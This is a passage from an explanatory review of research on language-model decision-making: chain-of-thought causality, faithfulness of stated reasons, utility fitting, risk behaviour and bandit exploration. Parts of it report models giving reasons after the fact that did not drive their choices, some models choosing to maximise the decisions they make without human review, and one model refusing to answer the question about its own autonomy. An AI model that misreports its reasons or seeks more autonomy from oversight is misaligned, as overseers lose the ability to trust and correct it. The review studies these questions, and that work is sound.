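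The researchers then traced how 1,276 of the agent's decisions formed, by forcing a move at up to 80 points in each chain of thought. The probability of the move the agent eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The preferred move stopped changing at a median of 49% of the way through the chain of thought. The text stated a clear choice in 753 decisions, and in all but one of them the preference had settled before that statement, typically about 520 tokens earlier.

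The agent's preferred move changed six times on average before the commitment point, so the agent was not defending a single favourite from the start, though some of these changes may not have been considered reversals. In Datta and colleagues' study, Qwen3-4B changed its preferred answer to mathematics problems about seven times on average, but fewer than two changes remained after the researchers filtered out the short-lived ones.

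Corrected beliefs explain few of the agent's changes of preferred move. The researchers repeatedly asked it about nearby walls, the key and the door. The correctness of any of its answers changed in only 14 of the 682 cases where its preferred move changed. In three further cases, the agent walked into a wall even though it correctly reported that the way was blocked, which researchers who study exploration call a knowing-doing gap.

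To test whether the written reasoning influenced the choice, the researchers combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another that had led to a different move. They did this 396 times, cutting the reasoning near the beginning, middle and end. Depending on the cut, the model gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move from the decision that supplied the reasoning. It gave only 0.13 to 0.17 to the move from the decision that supplied the prompt, although the prompt showed the actual grid.

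This is strong evidence that the text affects the action, but not that the agent follows an argument in it. Most of the sentences before commitment describe the grid, so the transplanted text may have misled the agent about where it was. The agent may then have chosen a move that would have been sensible from that other square.

Changing the activations had much less effect. Steering produced the intended move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random change of the same size. Even replacing the whole internal state over the last 12 reasoning tokens redirected only 21% of moves. Steering may have worked better in the tool-call experiments because the model had a yes-or-no choice instead of four directions, or because Esakkiraja and colleagues kept steering while the model wrote.

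### What the text does before commitment

Even if half of the reasoning comes after the model commits to an answer, the earlier half may still determine that answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tested the two parts separately on mathematics, logic and science problems. They kept only the cases where reasoning made the model much more confident in its answer. A single sentence usually produced most of this increase. On average, that sentence came 43% to 68% of the way through the text in gpt-oss-20b, depending on the task, and 13% to 23% of the way through in Gemma 4 26B.

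The researchers then changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning about competition mathematics. When they corrupted 20% of the numbers up to the decisive sentence and made the model answer at that point, it kept its original answer in 61% of runs. When they corrupted 20% of the numbers after that sentence, it kept its answer in 95%. With half of the numbers corrupted, it kept its answer in 27% and 72% of runs, respectively. Some of the gap arises because the model still had access to the correct earlier working when the later numbers were corrupted. Even so, the results show that its answer depended on what it had written before the decisive sentence.

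In a good proportion of gpt-oss-20b's solutions, forcing an answer early in the text also revealed one or more rival answers that the model held with high confidence and later dropped. These solutions were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer. The same rival answers tended to come up when the model solved a problem again, which suggests that they were real candidates rather than random slips. This is fairly direct evidence that the model considers more than one option, although it seems to consider them one after another rather than at the same time.

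The content of the text matters too, and not only its length or style. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, gave five open models either their own reasoning or a substitute of the same length, and then forced an answer. Accuracy changed as follows, compared with no reasoning at all:

| Text given to the model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
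|---|---|
| Its own reasoning | +18 to +33 |
| The same tokens in random order | 0 to +11 |
| Random tokens | −4 to +4 |
| Reasoning about another question | −18 to +3 |

Kambhampati and colleagues trained models to solve mazes using reasoning that belonged to other mazes, and the models stayed accurate. Ballon and colleagues instead used models with ordinary training and swapped in the wrong reasoning only during testing. That reasoning either didn't help the models or hurt their performance.

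The tool-call results are compatible with all this if the early probes detect a tendency that is strong on easy choices, where the text rarely overturns it, and weak on hard problems, where the text does much to determine the answer. Random sampling also limits what an early probe can show, because every run on the same prompt has the same activations before the first reasoning token. If some runs end in a tool call and others don't, the difference must have arisen while the model was writing or choosing its action. The early activations can make a tool call very likely, but they can't determine the outcome of a particular run when the runs differ.

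A model may compare options even if it settles on a choice before it writes anything. With its search switched off, the chess network still looked ahead in a single pass over a position, and Claude 3.5 Haiku had two rhyme words active before it began a line. A buying agent's network might similarly compare both suppliers while it reads the request. A probe that predicts only the final order can't distinguish such a comparison from a habit. Esakkiraja and colleagues didn't look for traces of the rejected option, so their results don't show whether a comparison took place.

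### Reasons that a model gives later

People often ask a model about a choice afterwards. They might ask the buying agent the next day why it picked the slow supplier. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) warns against what he calls deferred commitment, the error of treating a later report of a choice or its reason as evidence that the choice or reason existed earlier.

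He demonstrated the error with a guessing game. He told Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B to choose secretly from ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". When he later asked which option they had chosen, they named one as if from memory. But every run had reached "DONE" with exactly the same text and therefore the same internal state, and the later answers were spread across all ten options. A model can't have picked 3 in one run and 7 in another before he asked, because the runs were identical until then.

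The models could keep to a secret choice when they were given one. If the prompt said that the secret choice was option 8, they later gave that option a probability of about 99.9%. When the software drew a choice at random and added it to the conversation, the models stuck to it in about 99% of cases.

After a random draw settled the choice, the models gave reasons that suited the option drawn, though those reasons had played no part in selecting it. When Shkolnikov supplied both a choice and a reason beforehand, the models reported the supplied reason. An explanation given after a choice can therefore be accurate, but the explanation alone doesn't show that it is.

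A chain of thought can influence a model's action because the model writes it before acting, whereas a reason that the buying agent gives the next day can't have influenced the order. The same caution applies when a model reports how much weight it gave to price or speed. If the agent says it chose the faster supplier because delays were expensive, someone can check this by repeating the original order with a lower cost of delay and seeing whether the choice changes.

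## Do they weigh trade-offs consistently?

To check whether a model has given the real reason for a choice, researchers need to know how much each consideration influenced it. They can estimate this from many choices that involve a trade-off, such as between a cheaper supplier and a faster one. If one supplier were both cheaper and faster, a buying agent's choice of it would not show how the agent weighs price against speed.

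### Inferring weights from choices

Suppose a model chooses between flats that have grades for rent and commute. The usual method assumes that the model gives each attribute a weight β and adds up the weighted differences between the flats. If d is the number of grades by which flat A beats flat B on an attribute (negative if A is worse), the probability of choosing A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = β_rent × d_rent + β_commute × d_commute

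This is a logistic model. If the weight is 0.8 for rent and 0.4 for commute, and flat A is two grades better on rent but three grades worse on commute, then z = 2 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.4 = 0.4, and the AI system should choose A about 60% of the time. If A's commute were only one grade worse, z would be 1.2 and the probability 77%.

Researchers show the model many pairs of flats, find the weights that best fit its choices, and check whether those weights predict its choices between new pairs. In the grid-world study, researchers inferred the agent's values from its moves. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) fitted a similar choice rule to people and models.

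A model whose weights predict its new choices is consistent, but the weights may still be bad. For example, a model that always accepts an extra hour of travel to save a dollar in rent is consistent, but it would give most tenants bad advice. A model may also be unable to report its weights.

### Stated reasons and fitted weights

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) compared models' fitted weights with the reasons the models gave for their choices. The models chose between two imaginary drugs, public policies or pieces of software. Each option was graded low, medium or high on four attributes, such as a drug's efficacy and safety, and every pair involved a trade-off. The model also named the attribute that had mattered most to its choice.

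The study covered GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning. For each of the eight settings and each theme, Freedman and Toni fitted weights to the answers on 400 problems and tested those weights on 100 others. They presented every problem in four versions, changing the order of the attributes and of the options, and asked for three answers to each version.

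| Theme | Fitted weights predict the choice | Stated reason matches the fitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 77.9% | 57.4% |
| Policy | 83.2% | 69.7% |
| Software | 80.0% | 55.9% |
| All | 80.4% | 61.0% |

A rule that gave all four attributes the same weight was about 11% less accurate at predicting choices, so the models favoured some attributes over others. Some of the wrong predictions reflect unstable choices, since two answers to the same problem agreed only 73% of the time across all versions and repeats.

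The 61% figure understates how accurate the stated reasons were. Freedman and Toni counted a match when the model named the attribute that contributed most, in weight times difference, to the option the weights predicted. But the weights predicted the wrong option in about a fifth of cases, and a model is unlikely to explain its choice by naming the main advantage of the option it rejected. If none of those cases matched, the stated reason matched in about 76% of the rest. Near-ties between the two largest contributions also explain some mismatches. In a separate analysis based on the options the models chose, the stated reason disagreed with the weights in 42% of cases where these contributions were closest and in 11% where they were furthest apart.

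In the remaining mismatches, the fitted weights were a better guide to what affected the choice. Freedman and Toni removed one attribute from the description in 314 cases where the stated and fitted reasons differed. Removing the attribute with the largest fitted contribution changed the choice 59% of the time, compared with 36% for the attribute the model had named. The models weren't naming attributes at random, though. When the researchers replaced a drug's durability with the symmetry of its packaging, the models almost never gave symmetry as their reason.

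Extended reasoning improved the match in all three themes for Qwen3 and both GPT-5 models. The match got worse for Ministral, but Ministral's reasoning version was a separately trained model.

### Models that can report their weights

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) instead trained models to have weights that the researchers had chosen. They gave each of 100 characters one kind of decision to make, such as Macbeth choosing a flat. Every decision involved five attributes, each with a random weight between −100 and 100, so Macbeth might want a small flat with low ceilings. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024, on 50 choices by each character without showing the models the weights. The models' later choices closely followed the intended weights, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87 (1 is perfect).

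The researchers then asked the models, in a fresh conversation, how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The correlation between these answers and the weights that best fitted the models' choices was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Before this training, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about what people like doesn't explain the result.

Further training on correct reports for half of the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. It also raised the correlations for new characters whose preferences nobody had trained into the models, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The best result that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people is about 0.80. They leave open whether the models find their weights by introspection. Training on the choices may have taught the models to describe the weights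 as a side effect.

These results are compatible with Freedman and Toni's, partly because the two studies asked different questions. Suppose flat A is smaller than flat B, but one grade better on rent and three grades better on commute. With the weights above, rent contributes 0.8 to choosing A and commute 1.2. A model that correctly reports giving rent twice the weight of commute would still be wrong to name rent as its main reason for choosing A.

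A correlation of about 0.5 also leaves room for many errors. If the weights are spread evenly from −100 to 100, a model that reported the right direction for every weight but gave them all the same size would reach a correlation of about 0.87. So both studies found that models could report what drove their choices, but only partly.

### Fitting a single scale of value

A model could weigh rent against commute consistently and still have no overall order of preference among unrelated things. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether a single scale of value, or utility function, could describe a model's choices among 500 imagined outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time, asked which one the model would prefer, and required an answer of "A" or "B". They presented each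 pair in both orders and combined the answers.

Because models don't always answer the same way, the researchers gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model prefers x to y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the bell curve. If x has an average utility of 1.0 and y of 0.4, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 73% of the time.

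These utilities described larger models better than smaller ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Larger models also gave each gamble a utility closer to the average utility of its possible results. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Probes could also predict the utilities from the models' activations, but this evidence is only correlational.

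The most disputed finding was that, for GPT-4o, about ten lives in the United States had the same utility as one in Japan. Mazeika and colleagues calculated this exchange rate by varying the number N of people in each outcome, fitting the curve U(N) = a ln N + b for each country, and finding the numbers with equal utility. Utility on such a curve rises by the same amount each time N grows tenfold, so a modest difference in utility between two countries can produce a large exchange rate.

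### Forced answers and order effects

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) describes a repeat of the comparison between countries, this time with "no preference" as an allowed answer. GPT-4o gave that answer for every pair. Without that option, it ranked the countries again.

The ranking may therefore come from slight tendencies that appear only when the model has to take a side. But the neutral answers don't prove that GPT-4o is impartial, because it may have learned that neutrality is the acceptable reply. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that it may deny such preferences when asked directly. Neither format shows what the model would do if it had to distribute aid between countries.

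The order of the options also affects which one a model chooses. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), every open-weight model except Gemma 4 tended to favour the first option. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) reports that Llama 3.2 3B always chose the first option, while GPT-4o showed little or no such bias. Asking in both orders, as Mazeika and colleagues did, keeps this bias from looking like a preference. But a model that always picks the first option then looks indifferent between all outcomes, even though it isn't comparing them.

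Cycles are rare in newer tests too. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports transitivity scores from 0.957 for Qwen3 8B to 1.000 for OpenAI's frontier models. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) applies a stricter test to seven open-weight models. If a model has one ranking plus random noise, and prefers x to y 90% of the time and y to z 90% of the time, it should prefer x to z at least 90% of the time. A rate of 70% would fail this test without creating a cycle.

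Nearly every combination of model and task failed the test for consistency, even with the wording and order fixed. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, gpt-oss-20b sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may draw on several rankings, each consistent in itself. Suppose a buying agent ranks three suppliers A, B, C in a third of its runs, B, C, A in another third, and C, A, B in the rest. It then prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each two thirds of the time. A mixture of rankings often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking. In the car dilemmas, one ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B's choices, while gpt-oss-20b's required about four. Someone who asks a model with several rankings for advice only once can't tell which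 ranking produced the answer.

### Gains, losses and wording

People's preferences also change with wording. In a well-known problem, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 for certain, and another has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Most people choose the first programme. If the description of the first programme instead says that 400 people will die for certain, many switch to the gamble, although the outcomes are the same.

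*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025 on this problem and three similar ones, requiring them to answer without reasoning first. The models chose the safe option less often when the description mentioned losses, by 27 to 79 percentage points depending on the model. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 100% to 38%.

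The researchers then let the models read up to four cards with details about the options. This reduced GPT-4.1's gap from 62 points to 4, but GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66. Most of the details counted against the gamble, so they may have led GPT-4.1 to choose the safe option under either wording without making it less sensitive to wording.

Models that reason before answering are much more consistent. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models on choices between gambles. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 chose almost exactly as if they were maximising the average payoff, and the order and wording of the gambles made little difference. Both affected the choices of conversational models such as GPT-4.1. Comparisons between related open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning explains much of the difference. However, the test used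 variations on only three pairs of gambles.

Wording can still matter when a model gives advice. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) reports tests of seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on high-stakes questions that stated the same probability as either a gain or a loss. According to Chandramouli and Gernand's summary, switching the wording changed the type of recommendation in about a third of cases. Most of these changes were to or from an uncertain answer, and few were direct reversals.

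### Newer models and risk

A model that calculates the average payoff and picks the higher one should give the same answer when the wording of the question changes, because the numbers stay the same. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) found evidence in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* that newer models increasingly do this. They offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens (otherwise nothing) and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens, and recorded the amount at which each model switched from the gamble to the sure option. A model that chooses only by average payoff should switch at about 10. One that switches at 7 is giving up about 3 tokens on average to avoid the risk.

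Mikaelson and colleagues changed the wording in 68 ways and also varied the order and format. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 switched at almost the same point every time. Claude Opus 5's switching point moved by about 0.4 to 1.5 tokens, depending on the type of change. The researchers describe Opus 5 as the most stable of the four, but their figures measure spread, and Opus 5 had the largest spread, so it was the least stable.

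*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports similar behaviour in slightly older models. GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3 and three others took the gamble at least 94% of the time when its average payoff was higher than the sure amount, and at most 10% when it was lower. Across nine models, the evidence that they weighed losses more heavily than gains was weak and inconsistent.

Stable answers to one question don't guarantee the same attitude to risk elsewhere. Mikaelson and colleagues also varied who would receive the tokens, and in another test raised the average payoff from 10 dollars to 10 million:

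| Model | Switching point, tokens for itself | Switching point, tokens for a person | Average payoff given up at $10 | Average payoff given up at $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.5 | 9.5 | 0% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.1 | 8.0 | 5% | 15% |

The sure amounts were whole numbers of tokens, so a model that switches between 9 and 10 scores 9.5, which counts as neutral towards risk. All four models became more cautious as the sums grew. At the highest stakes, Opus 5 treated about 8.5 million dollars for certain as equal to an even chance of 5 or 15 million. A company that tested an agent only on small purchases could therefore misjudge how it would handle large ones.

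### When the highest average is the wrong goal

Always choosing the option with the highest average makes a model consistent, but whether that is sensible depends on what the numbers represent. In one of Mikaelson and colleagues' scenarios, a teachers' pension fund can earn a certain 5.5% a year or take a gamble with equal chances of earning 12% or 2%. The gamble has the higher average return, at 7%. But if the fund needs 5% to pay its pensions, the gamble has a 50% chance of leaving it short. Opus 5 raised this kind of objection and chose the certain return. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were also strongly cautious in this scenario.

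Another scenario concerned how many decisions out of every 100 the model could make without human review. The model chose between a fixed number and an even chance of 80 or 10, which averages 45. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash turned down a guaranteed 34 because 45 is more. Opus 5 accepted a guaranteed 14, writing that it shouldn't try to maximise its own autonomy and that oversight catches its mistakes. These explanations may not be the real causes of the choices, but they fit a broader pattern. Opus 5 was strongly cautious in six of the 13 realistic scenarios, while most other models nearly always chose the option with the higher average.

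Newer models choose the option with the higher average more often than older models do. Better arithmetic doesn't explain the difference, because most older models also calculated the averages correctly but then more often chose based on details of the situation instead. When models did choose the option with the higher average, the share of choices made without discussing the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

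A model can also be stable without maximising the average. When a low result in the scenario would close a bridge, for example, cautious models kept to the safe option under every rewording. They were much less stable when a low result only meant less of something, such as revenue. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that choices are stable when the situation points clearly to a single rule, whatever that rule is.

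The tests used only gambles with even odds, so they don't show how the models handle a small risk of disaster. The main comparison excluded the newer Claude Opus 5.5 because it refused to answer so often. It refused the question about its own autonomy 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first.

Users can also tell a model how much weight to give each factor. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* found that price alone predicted all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's choices when the model was told to choose as a student on a tight budget. A factory could tell its buying agent what a day's delay costs, so the agent doesn't have to assume a figure.

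### Trade-offs that affect the work

Most of these experiments asked about imaginary outcomes. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether such preferences affect how well a model works. The utilities they fitted for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, predicted 94.4% of new choices. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low.

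Other language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake. Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. The models that wrote the entries could have done better, because entries written after they were explicitly asked for effort beat entries written without that request 76.8% of the time.

In three of the four groups of outcomes, both the preferred and the less preferred outcome involved saving lives, so the models may have had good reason to write well for either. A larger moral difference did have an effect, as entries written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no cause attached. The fitted utilities therefore predicted further choices of the same kind, but not how well the models worked.

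In everyday work, agents often have to weigh accuracy against cost. If a correct answer is worth a dollar and a web search raises the chance of one from 80% to 90%, the search is worth up to ten cents. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) compares letting models decide when to use a tool with always using it and never using it. Four of the seven models made redundant calls and performed worse. Unnecessary calls also add delay and expense, and fees for outside services can make up most of an agent's running costs.

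Agents may weigh trade-offs better when given the relevant quantities. A coding agent, for instance, can submit a program straight away or first write and run a test, which takes less effort than a wrong submission would waste. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) gave agents an estimate of how likely each possibility was, so that they could weigh the effort of checking against the risk of being wrong. The agents' decisions came closer to optimal in a synthetic task, in answering questions with a search tool, and in a coding task that involved reading files.

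## Do they try uncertain options in order to learn?

Agents often lack the information they need to weigh a trade-off, and sometimes they can get it only by trying an option. A buying agent can't learn how reliably a new supplier delivers without placing an order, which may arrive late. Exploration means trying an uncertain option to learn from the result, while exploitation means taking the option that looks best so far.

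Researchers study this choice with bandit problems, which take their name from slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). As Chen, Lv and Xie (2026) explain in *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits*, the agent repeatedly picks one of several options and sees a payoff that varies at random. In the simplest version, each option has a fixed average payoff μ that the agent doesn't know. The agent's regret after T steps is what it lost, on average, by not always taking the best option:

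Regret(T) = Σ (μ* − μ(aₜ))

Here μ* is the average payoff of the best option, μ(aₜ) is that of the option chosen at step t, and the sum runs over all T steps.

A greedy agent, which always picks the option with the best record so far, can get stuck on a worse one. Suppose one supplier delivers on time 60% of the time and another 50%, and the agent starts by ordering once from each. There is a 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% chance that the better supplier's first delivery is late and the other's is on time. The agent then never returns to the better supplier, because that supplier's record stays at zero and the other's always stays above zero. This alone loses an average of 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 on-time deliveries per order, however long the agent continues. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any number of options there are problems in which a greedy agent's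 regret (its expected total shortfall compared with always choosing the best option) grows in proportion to time like this.

### A bonus for uncertainty

The best-known remedy is the upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB. It gives each option a score and picks the highest:

score = mean + √(2 ln t / n)

The mean is the option's average payoff so far, on a scale from 0 to 1, n is how often the agent has tried it, and t is the total number of tries. Suppose a buying agent has placed 20 orders and given each delivery a mark between 0 and 1:

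| Supplier | Orders | Average mark | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 16 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.21 |
| New | 4 | 0.50 | 1.22 | 1.72 |

A greedy agent would order from the familiar supplier again, but UCB picks the new one. If the new supplier's average stays at 0.50, it gets eight more orders before the rule switches back. Because ln t keeps growing, the bonus of an option that isn't chosen slowly rises, so UCB never abandons an option for good. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) cites the standard result that regret under UCB grows only logarithmically with time, and that no method can achieve slower growth in the long run. Thompson sampling explores through its random draws instead.

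### Ten buttons and fifty steps

Research on whether language models explore without such a rule largely began with *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024). The researchers described bandit problems to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 and included the history of choices and payoffs in the prompt. Only GPT-4 explored satisfactorily, and only when it used a chain of thought and was given a ready-made summary of the history.

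The models did poorly partly because they had trouble interpreting the history of past choices and rewards. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025) gave models a finished history and asked only for the best option, which requires no exploration. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did poorly, and tended to get worse as the history grew longer or the options became harder to tell apart. GPT-5 models did well. An agent that can't work out which option has had the best results will also exploit poorly, so its bandit score is weak evidence of how well it explores.

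Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, separated several causes of failure in Google's Gemma 2 models from 2024, which have 2, 9 or 27 billion weights. The models pressed coloured buttons for 50 steps, and each button gave a reward that varied randomly around its own average. With ten buttons and a short chain of thought, the smallest model tried 40% of the buttons on average and the two larger ones tried 65%. Without a chain of thought, all three tried about 25%. With twenty buttons, even the largest models tried only 45%. After the first ten steps, the models tried almost no new buttons and mostly returned to the best of those they had already tried.

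The smallest model also tended to copy frequent presses. Schmied and colleagues took short histories of random presses and repeated the last press up to 100 times. The 2B model then chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, although the history showed a better one. The 27B model did so 14% of the time. Schmied and colleagues suspect that this tendency comes from training on text. It resembles an imitator treating its own past actions as if an expert had chosen them.

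### Working out the right choice and not making it

To find out whether the 27B model failed because it didn't know how to explore, Schmied and colleagues told it to write out the UCB rule, calculate the scores and act on them. Its calculations identified the right button 87% of the time, but in those cases it usually made the greedy choice anyway, a mismatch called the knowing-doing gap. The paper's introduction gives the share of greedy choices in those cases as 64%, while its results section gives 58% for the greedy choice and 21% for the right button.

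The researchers counted a choice as greedy when the model pressed the button with the highest score among those it had already tried, but not the highest score overall. UCB ranks untried buttons first, so in all these cases the highest-scoring button was one the model had never pressed. The model fails the fourth test for deliberation in these cases because it did not act on its own valuation.

Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2B and 9B models with reinforcement learning on their own reasoning, using the payoffs as the reward. Regret fell for both sizes. The share of the ten buttons that the 2B model tried rose by 12 percentage points. After histories with at most ten repeats, it picked the most frequent button 35% of the time, down from 70%, but it still copied heavily when there were many repeats. It also still explored much less than UCB. Giving it a bonus point during training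 for each new button it tried raised the share it tried from 50% to 70%. Schmied and colleagues also conclude that training narrowed the knowing-doing gap, but their figures for the gap come from the 27B model, which was not part of the main training runs.

Making the models press every button once at the start helped most. The 27B model then nearly matched UCB. It could use the information well enough, but didn't collect it unprompted.

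Choi and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B, another small model from 2024, different amounts of help with the same rule. The model repeatedly had to delegate arithmetic questions to one of two other agents, which answered correctly 60% and 40% of the time. A run counted as locked in to the worse agent if the model mostly chose that agent in the last ten rounds.

| How the choice was made | Locked in to the worse agent | Regret |
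|---|---|---|
| Model with the record of both agents | 50% | 20.0 |
| Model with the UCB formula | 23% | 13.5 |
| Model with UCB scores from a calculator | 0% | 9.9 |
| UCB without a model | 0% | 9.8 |

On its own, the model did no better at the end than if it had picked an option by coin toss at the start and stuck with it. With calculated scores, it did practically as well as the rule. Gemma, by contrast, failed to follow scores that it had worked out correctly, but it had ten buttons and mostly went wrong when it should have tried a new one. That situation rarely arises with only two options. A developer who wants reliable exploration can have the harness apply the rule.

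### Adding randomness

Another apparent remedy is to raise the temperature, which makes the software's random choice of tokens more even. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, tested this on DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5. The model played 200 games per setting, and in each game it chose between planets X and Y 100 times in search of gold.

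When both planets gave a reward 25% of the time, the models nearly always started with planet X. At temperature 0, they chose the same planet at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of games. DeepSeek and Gemini switched after 3% of failures, and GPT-4.1 after 9%. Sticking to one planet does not lower the expected reward when both are equally good, but there was no way to tell that they were without trying both.

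When one planet paid out 75% of the time and the other 25%, the models usually found the better one and collected about 73 or 74 payoffs at low or moderate temperatures, close to the 75 that a perfect player would expect. DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 hardly ever switched after a failure later in the game, even at temperature 2. At that temperature Gemini switched after about half of its failures, but its average fell to 50 payoffs. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to invalid answers, but only about 2% of answers were invalid. The fall must be due more to Gemini choosing the better planet just 65% of the time, down from 98%.

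Raising the temperature can have little effect on which option a model chooses. Going from 1 to 2 takes the square root of the odds between two tokens. If the odds favor X by 999 to 1, they become about 32 to 1, and the model still chooses X 97% of the time. The added randomness also doesn't depend on how much the agent has left to learn about each option, whereas UCB's bonus does.

Wang and colleagues allowed only a one-token answer, so their models couldn't reason first. Choi and colleagues let GPT-4 and GPT-5 reason, and told them to consider how often they had tried each agent. When the agents' success rates were 60% and 50%, both models still tended to settle early on one agent, sometimes the worse one, and choose it in nearly all of the 50 rounds. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than GPT-4.

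Fifty rounds are too few for any method to reliably identify the better agent in this test. Even after 25 tries of each agent, the standard error of the difference between their observed accuracies is about 14 percentage points, while the true difference is only 10. Early commitment is a clearer mistake when the difference is large. For example, Qwen2.5-7B often gave nearly every question to an agent that was right 10% of the time, although the other was right 50% of the time.

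### Names that suggest the answer

The options' names don't matter in a textbook bandit problem, but they could influence a language model's choices. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested Qwen3-32B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite on problems with three options, with rewards of 75, 50 and 25. In the main comparison, each option always gave the same reward, so trying each one once was enough to find the best.

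For a farming problem, the researchers named the options with random strings, adjectives such as "Phenomenal" and "Repulsive", the ranks "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", or descriptions such as "Productive Grassland" and "Arid Desert". Helpful names matched the payoffs. To make the names misleading, the researchers swapped those of the best and worst options. The next table gives the results for a similar problem about recommending clothes, on a scale where 0 means always choosing the best option and 1 means always choosing the worst. Each pair lists the result for helpful names first, then the result for misleading names.

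| Names | Qwen3-32B | OLMo 3.1 32B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks | 0.01 / 0.90 | 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.15 / 0.22 |
| Descriptions | 0.04 / 0.86 | 0.07 / 0.91 | 0.07 / 0.56 |
| Adjectives | 0.10 / 0.34 | 0.10 / 0.90 | 0.15 / 0.15 |
| Random strings | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.15 |

UCB, which ignores names, scored 0.15. Qwen3 and OLMo did better than UCB when the names were helpful, because they went straight to the best option, but they often kept choosing the worst option when the names were misleading. Gemini mostly matched UCB, except when descriptions drew on knowledge about clothes. Each condition had only ten runs, so small differences mean little, but the largest ones are probably not due to chance.

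The models explored much more when the payoffs were negative (−25, −50 and −75), even though the differences between them were the same as before. Austin and colleagues think the models judge a payoff against the range they expect from their training text. A first result of 25 looks acceptable to an agent that doesn't know another option pays 75, while a loss suggests something better is available.

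### When it makes sense to explore very little

Austin and colleagues acknowledge that such expectations may be the reason to use a language model. A farmer doesn't plant wheat in a desert to find out whether it grows. If a model has a strong prior, meaning a confident belief before it sees any results, exploring very little can be the best policy.

Suppose an agent already knows what the grassland yields. It thinks there is a 1% chance that the desert yields 50 more per season and a 99% chance that it yields 50 less, and one season there would show which is true. With N seasons left, trying the desert on average gains 0.01 × 50 × N and loses 0.99 × 50, so it is worthwhile only if N is more than 99. If the agent thought the desert had a 10% chance of being better, it should try the desert whenever more than nine seasons remain.

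Exploring little is therefore rational if the prior is accurate, few decisions remain, or a bad trial would have very bad consequences. The agent also has to respond to evidence that its prior may be wrong. When Austin and colleagues warned the models that names might be misleading, exploration tended to rise only slightly. It rose much more when they also told the models to explore, although an agent with a well-founded prior should have needed only the warning.

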